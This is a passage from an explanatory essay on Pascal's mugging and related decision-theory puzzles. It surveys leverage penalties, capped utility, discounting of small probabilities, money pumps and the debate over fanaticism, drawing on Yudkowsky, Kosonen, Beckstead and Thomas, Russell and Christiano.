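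He also noticed that the agent in the alley shouldn't have refused. Suppose the burning hole is a billion times more probable if the stranger is telling the truth. The probability that he is telling the truth then rises from 1/N to about 10^9/N, and paying him saves

(10^9/N) × N = 10^9

lives on average. The agent should hand over the $5 while remaining practically certain that it will do no good. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "overly clever", but less stupid than refusing, because the agent at least responds to evidence.

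With this penalty, a mugger can no longer succeed by naming a larger number, but he can still succeed by producing evidence. When the penalty for complexity is included, a 100-bit story needs evidence favouring it by 2^100 to 1 before the offer's expected value reaches one life. The evidence must also favour an honest stranger over a swindler who is faking it, and most tricks fail to do this.

Yudkowsky says he would pay for a different reason. If he saw strong evidence for something he had given a probability of 10^(−100), he would suspect that he had worked out that probability wrongly. An agent with limited computing power can't foresee everything its assumptions imply, so it should sometimes revise its prior instead of updating from it. His imaginary mugger then argues that, since seeing the hole would change Yudkowsky's mind and nobody can see more than a limited amount of evidence,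 the story must already be probable enough to justify paying. Yudkowsky admits that this follows from the probability calculus but refuses to pay unless the mugger produces the hole instead of just asking him to imagine it. He had no precise rule for when an agent should rethink its prior, and he called the whole problem "wide-open".

### Choosing a prior for its consequences

Some critics object to the leverage penalty because it suits people who have already decided not to pay the mugger. They argue that probabilities should describe the world, and that lowering one because we dislike the decision it leads to is motivated reasoning. If an agent chooses badly, they say, we should change its utility function, which expresses its preferences, or the rule that combines utilities with probabilities.

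One defender replies that we accept Occam's razor because we couldn't learn or plan without some such assumption, even though any evidence for it relies on the assumption itself. The defender thinks we may likewise assume that we have no astronomical influence, since we couldn't make sensible decisions otherwise.

Too many priors pass this test. Someone could favour simple hypotheses in general but make an exception for one elaborate hypothesis about umbrellas, and still learn and plan. If usefulness is the only requirement, we can't criticise the exception until it does harm.

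Another approach is to base the penalty on experience. Suppose an agent's past actions suggest that the value of an action follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an action is worth at least 10 units is then about 8 in 10^24, and for 20 units it is about 3 in 10^89. These chances shrink so fast that no large promise would tempt the agent. But we can learn little from everyday decisions about beings from outside the universe, and an agent that relied on this curve would also dismiss rare disasters that do happen.

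Hanson's argument is better than either of these because it starts from how many people could have such influence, and would apply even if nobody had ever met a mugger. But it isn't free of the suspicion. Yudkowsky says he accepts the penalty partly because he has found no other way to make the sums converge. He also looks for a reality that would match the penalty, and describes one in which every program exists to a degree that depends on its length and divides this existence among its parts. He calls this existence "magical reality fluid" to avoid mistaking the idea for an explanation.

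### A cap on utility

De Blanc preferred to change the utilities. Suppose that no outcome is better than B or worse than −B. Then, whatever probabilities the agent assigns,

|Σ P(o) × U(o)| ≤ Σ P(o) × B = B

so the sums always converge. A cap also limits what a mugger can charge. If he has a probability p of keeping his promise, the promise can't add more than p × B to the expected utility of an agent that starts at zero. Such an agent shouldn't give up c units for any promise with a probability below c/B.

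For example, an agent might value x extra days of happy life at

U(x) = B × x ÷ (B + x)

with B set at 1,000,000. The first day is worth almost exactly 1 unit, a million days are worth 500,000, and no number of days is worth the full million. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave the mugger a 1 in 10^16 chance of delivering 1,000 quadrillion days, would now value the offer at a ten-billionth of a unit. His wallet is worth one unit, so he keeps it. The mugger would have to convince him that the chance was at least one in a million, and promising more days wouldn't help.

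A very high cap gives much less protection. With B at 10^20, the same offer is worth about 99 units and Pascal pays. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines a worse bargain and notes that a high enough cap wouldn't prevent it. Satan offers to toss a coin and create a million times Graham's number of happy planets if it lands heads. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will make the offer again. The chance of getting heads even once in all 20 million tosses is one in Graham's number. Pascal accepts on everyone's behalf, and after the coin lands tails he says the future is still great in expectation.

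Kosonen points out that the standard axioms behind expected utility theory already require utility to be capped. By the Continuity axiom, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y. If utility has no upper limit, X could be a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. Any chance of playing it, however small, also has infinite expected utility, so no gamble between X and Z is worse than Y, which violates Continuity.

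A cap on value causes problems when an outcome is already close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, suppose that 10^10 years of happy life bring someone extremely close to it. One gamble on a fair coin gives those years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. A second gives 10^80 years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the extra years add less value than the extra second of misery takes away, an agent with the cap has to choose the first gamble.

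Their next example is a utopia whose historians say that life has always been good but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Under the formula above, an extra unit of good adds (B ÷ (B + x))² to utility when the world already contains x. Suppose the cap, B, is 10^15 and a happy history contains 10^21 units. If the historians are right, an extra unit adds only about 10^(−12), so giving one unit to each of ten billion people adds about 0.01. If the conspiracy theory is true, the world contains far less good and each extra unit adds almost 1. If the theory has a one in 1,000 chance of being true, a policy that gives one unit to each of eleven people only if it is true is worth about 0.011. The capped agent prefers this policy to one that gives a unit to each of ten billion people only if the historians are right. Anyone who can maintain such a doubt can therefore influence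 the agent's choices without promising it a large payoff.

If the cap applies to the value of the whole world, the total also includes events that the agent can't affect. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would then have only trivial value if a great many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies. A cap on the agent's own happy days avoids this problem. Beckstead and Thomas also find it hard to believe that the badness of suffering is bounded, since a further year of misery doesn't seem less bad because many others came before it. Without a lower bound on value, a mugger who makes threats can keep raising the stakes.

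Kosonen adds that capping total welfare can lead to choices that are "better for no one and worse for some". Suppose 100 people could either receive 10 units each if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or enter a lottery that gives fifty of them 9.9 units each. Each person can expect 5 units on average from the coin and 4.95 from the lottery. With the same formula and a cap of 1,000 on the total, the coin is worth 250 and the lottery about 331, so the agent chooses the lottery. Some people would also choose the lottery because the coin might leave everybody with nothing, but the cap would favour it even if nobody cared about that risk.

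### Ignoring small chances

In a letter of 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the simpler rule of treating very improbable cases as if their probability were zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this rule, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting. An agent that ignores chances below one in a million would refuse Bostrom's mugger, whatever he promised.

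An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million can still be exploited by a slightly more credible mugger. It gives nothing to a mugger whose chance of delivering it puts at 0.9 in a million. But if some small trick raises that chance to 1.1 in a million and the agent has unbounded utility, it will give up everything it owns for a large enough promise. A cap on utility would limit how much it gives up in both cases.

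The threshold can't be too high either, because we often have good reason to act on unlikely possibilities. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes a woman with a slight cough who misses her mother's birthday party because she might give her grandfather COVID-19. The cough is probably an allergy, but her decision is still sensible because the possible harm is so much worse than disappointing her mother.

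Whether a chance falls below the threshold also depends on how an agent divides up the possibilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *Pascal's Mugging* notes that a 1 in 100 risk of extinction per century is also a 1 in 5.2 billion risk per minute. An agent with a threshold of one in a million would take the risk into account if it considered the century as a whole, but would ignore it if it considered each minute separately.

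An adversary can divide a large risk into parts small enough for this agent to ignore. Someone could offer it a penny to accept a one in two million chance of losing everything, then repeat the offer a million times. The agent would accept every time, earning at most $10,000 in total while facing about a 39 percent chance of ruin.

The same difficulty arises within a single gamble. Ten years of happy life could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas also consider a gamble that gives a number of happy years chosen at random between 0 and 1. Every exact number has probability zero, so the agent would ignore every possible outcome.

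They suggest a better version, called tail discounting. The agent arranges the outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the extremes, rather than asking how probable each outcome is. With a threshold of 1 percent, it would judge the random number of years by what happens between 0.01 and 0.99, and consider the rest only to break ties. It no longer matters how finely anyone describes the outcomes. But a person who spreads a risk over a million separate offers can still exploit the agent if it judges each offer separately.

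Tail discounting also lets tiny differences in probability near the threshold decide which option is better. If the chance of creating 10^80 happy lives were a trillionth of a percent below the threshold, it would be no better than a chance of creating one life that was just above it. Beckstead and Thomas add that the rule doesn't eliminate long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001, a large enough payoff with a probability of 0.000011 can still outweigh any certain good, which is hardly less objectionable than allowing this for smaller probabilities.

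### Paying to keep a ticket

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited more directly by a money pump, a series of offers, each acceptable to them, that leaves them worse off for certain. The money pump that worries Kosonen most exploits a violation of Independence, the axiom that if X is better than Y, then a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, other things being equal.

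Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a million. Ticket X gives it a two-in-a-million chance of a prize worth a billion units, and Ticket Y gives it 1,000 units for certain. The agent then learns that it will receive a ticket only if two fair coins both land heads.

| | Value once both coins have landed heads | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | 2,000 | 0, because the chance of the prize is one in two million |
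| Ticket Y | 1,000 | 250 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers Y. If both coins land heads, it prefers X.

Suppose the agent is due to receive Y, and a trader announces that after two heads he will let it swap Y for X for free. The agent can foresee that it would accept, so it expects to end up with X instead of Y, and it now considers X worthless. The trader then offers to cancel the swap for 100 units. Paying leaves the agent with prospects worth 250 − 100 = 150 units, which is better than nothing, so it pays. It will now receive Y after two heads and nothing otherwise, which it could have had for free by refusing the swap.

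An agent that doesn't look ahead loses in another way. If it starts with X, it will pay to swap X for Y before the toss. If both coins land heads, it will pay again to swap back to X.

The agent could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to keep Y and sticking to that decision. McClennen's resolute agent would do this, and an updateless agent would choose the same policy from its prior. But after two heads, the agent has to turn down a ticket it prefers, because of how things looked before the toss. It is in the same position as someone who pays Omega after tails. Kosonen discusses several ways to escape the money pump and concludes that it makes discounting small probabilities less plausible.

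Discounting also violates Continuity. Suppose a ticket gives exactly a one-in-a-million chance of winning the billion-unit prize, the smallest chance the agent counts. The agent prefers the ticket to one unit, and one unit to nothing. Continuity therefore requires it to prefer some gamble between the ticket and nothing to one unit for certain. But any risk of not getting the ticket lowers the chance of winning below the threshold, so the agent treats every such gamble as worthless and prefers the single unit.

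Despite these problems, Kosonen doesn't conclude that small probabilities always matter, but she also doesn't think that ignoring them would settle every argument about high stakes. According to a *Summary* of her work on the value of the far future, discounting small probabilities would protect us from Pascal's mugging but wouldn't show that we can neglect future generations. She rejects the argument that each person's chance of preventing human extinction is too small to take into account.

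### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

The cap and the threshold both make an agent refuse some offers that seem very good. Beckstead and Thomas argue that any way of refusing long shots does this, unless it gives up a basic principle about preferences.

In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent, so the expected number of years grows almost tenfold. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour, ends up with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that almost certainly won't work, and dies that night.

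| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability | Who stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | |
| 9 | 10^9 | 0.991 | An agent whose utility has a cap of a million years |
| 13,808 | 10^13,808 | just over 1 in a million | An agent that ignores chances below one in a million |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | |

The agent with the cap, using the earlier formula with years in place of days, does well, but it turns down Deal 10, which would multiply its billion years by ten at almost no extra risk. The agent with the threshold still accepts so many deals that it is nearly certain to die that night. The leverage penalty doesn't help here because the story fixes the probabilities, leaving no room for a sceptical prior.

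Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if, for any certain good and any probability above zero, it ranks that probability of some large enough finite prize above the certain good. A theory is *timid* if, in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. If a theory isn't timid, the devil can always offer another trade that counts as an improvement, and enough trades will bring the probability as low as he likes. If betterness is also transitive (whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C), then the final ticket is better than the first, and the theory is reckless. So every theory is reckless, timid or intransitive.

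Someone who thinks each deal is better than the one before, but the first is better than the last, has cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022) describes how to make money from such a person. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If you start with A, you will trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to exchange B for A, which leaves you with what you started with and less money. The devil could let the person make all 50,000 trades, sell the original one-year ticket back to them, and start again.

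Beckstead and Thomas describe a case that makes timidity harder to accept. A raffle gives a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version saves 10,000 people in 99 percent of the winning cases, but only 999 in the remaining 1 percent. The next version saves 100,000 or 998. Each change saves ten times as many people in nearly all the winning cases and one fewer in the rest, so each seems to be an improvement. After 1,000 changes, the raffle gives a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid theory, this may be no better than the original raffle. If so, at least one of the changes was not an improvement, which means that the loss of a single life outweighs a tenfold increase that is 99 times as likely.

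### The case for long shots

Hayden Wilkinson has defended recklessness under the name "fanaticism", which Russell also uses. Very few people like the conclusion, so the arguments for it begin with principles that seem hard to deny.

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity with a case about distant galaxies. Suppose n people will exist in a galaxy beyond our reach if some event happens, and we can't affect this. Our first option would create a trillion times n people nearby if the same event happens. Our second would create only n people nearby, and only if a different event happens that is a trillion times less likely. The first option is plainly better. But counting everyone, near and far, the first option gives a probability p of a vast population, while the second gives a very slightly higher probability of n people. A timid theory will sometimes deny that the first is better, because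 of people whom neither option affects. If we insist that distant lives make no difference, we have to give up timidity, and then either accept fanaticism or give up transitivity too.

Wilkinson's own argument, which Russell also examines, is that for someone who rejects fanaticism, the best choice today may depend on how well life went in India thousands of years ago. They may even know that the long shot would be better whatever historians discovered about ancient India, yet have to choose the safe option because they don't know which answer is right. This seems to violate a principle of reflection, which says that if we would make the same judgment whatever we learned about some question, we should make it already.

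Russell found that the general principles behind both arguments contradict the view they are meant to support. Let w be the number of happy lives that result from a St. Petersburg lottery W, so that w is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. A separate bonus coin creates two more lotteries:

| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
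| Heads | w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

X produces 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. These are W's probabilities with one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. If distant lives don't affect what is better here, then W nearby and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X nearby and Y far away. But two copies of W that depend on the same tosses produce 2w lives in total, exactly as many as X and Y together, so neither arrangement can be better if only the number of lives matters.

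The reflection principle fails for a similar reason. Suppose two independent St. Petersburg games, A and B, have payoffs in units of unbounded utility. Whatever B pays is finite, so once the agent knows the amount, it would rather have A, whose expected utility is infinite. By reflection, it should prefer A to B before it knows the result, and by the same reasoning with the games swapped, it should also prefer B to A.

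A trader could exploit this. An agent that holds B has no reason to pay for A, since the games are identical. But if the trader first reveals that B has paid 1,024 units, the agent will give up those units and a million more for A, which pays 2 units half the time. The agent would do better not to look. Russell and Yoaav Isaacs have argued that people with such preferences will pay to avoid information.

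Christiano's impossibility results for unbounded utility rest on a similar gamble. Suppose there is a poor outcome O and a series of better and better outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, where an even chance of the next outcome or O is always better than the current one for certain. Let G be a gamble that gives X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each outcome in G with an even chance of the next one or O improves every branch. The new gamble gives O with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. This is G with X₁ replaced by the worse outcome O, so improving every branch has made the whole gamble worse.

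The argument never calculates an expected utility, so a different formula for combining utilities and probabilities wouldn't avoid it. Beckstead and Thomas likewise show that every reckless theory must reject one of two very plausible principles about gambles. On such a theory, either a gamble can be worse than another even though it turns out at least as well in every case, or a gamble can be better than each of its possible outcomes.

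All of these proofs need gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. One could keep the principles for ordinary gambles and drop them for infinite ones, and Russell shows that suitably restricted versions support fanaticism again. He isn't persuaded by either argument and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. He thinks all the consistent positions are very strange. Christiano has said he became unhappy with unbounded utility for a more practical reason. He couldn't get coherent answers from it when he tried to work out, for instance, how valuable it would be to speed up technological progress.

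Recklessness about finite prizes also leads to an obsession with infinite ones. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than a hundred years for certain, then the same chance of living forever must also be better. The argument still works if the probability is a million times smaller. A reckless agent will therefore give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one, unless it is certain that the infinite prize is impossible.

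A cap may not protect an agent from this if the agent is unsure whether the cap is correct. Many philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about what is valuable like other uncertainty, by weighting each theory by its probability. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach, an agent that gives any credence to a reckless theory has to act recklessly itself. A mugger who can't make his promise more probable could instead ask the agent how certain it is that happiness has a limit.
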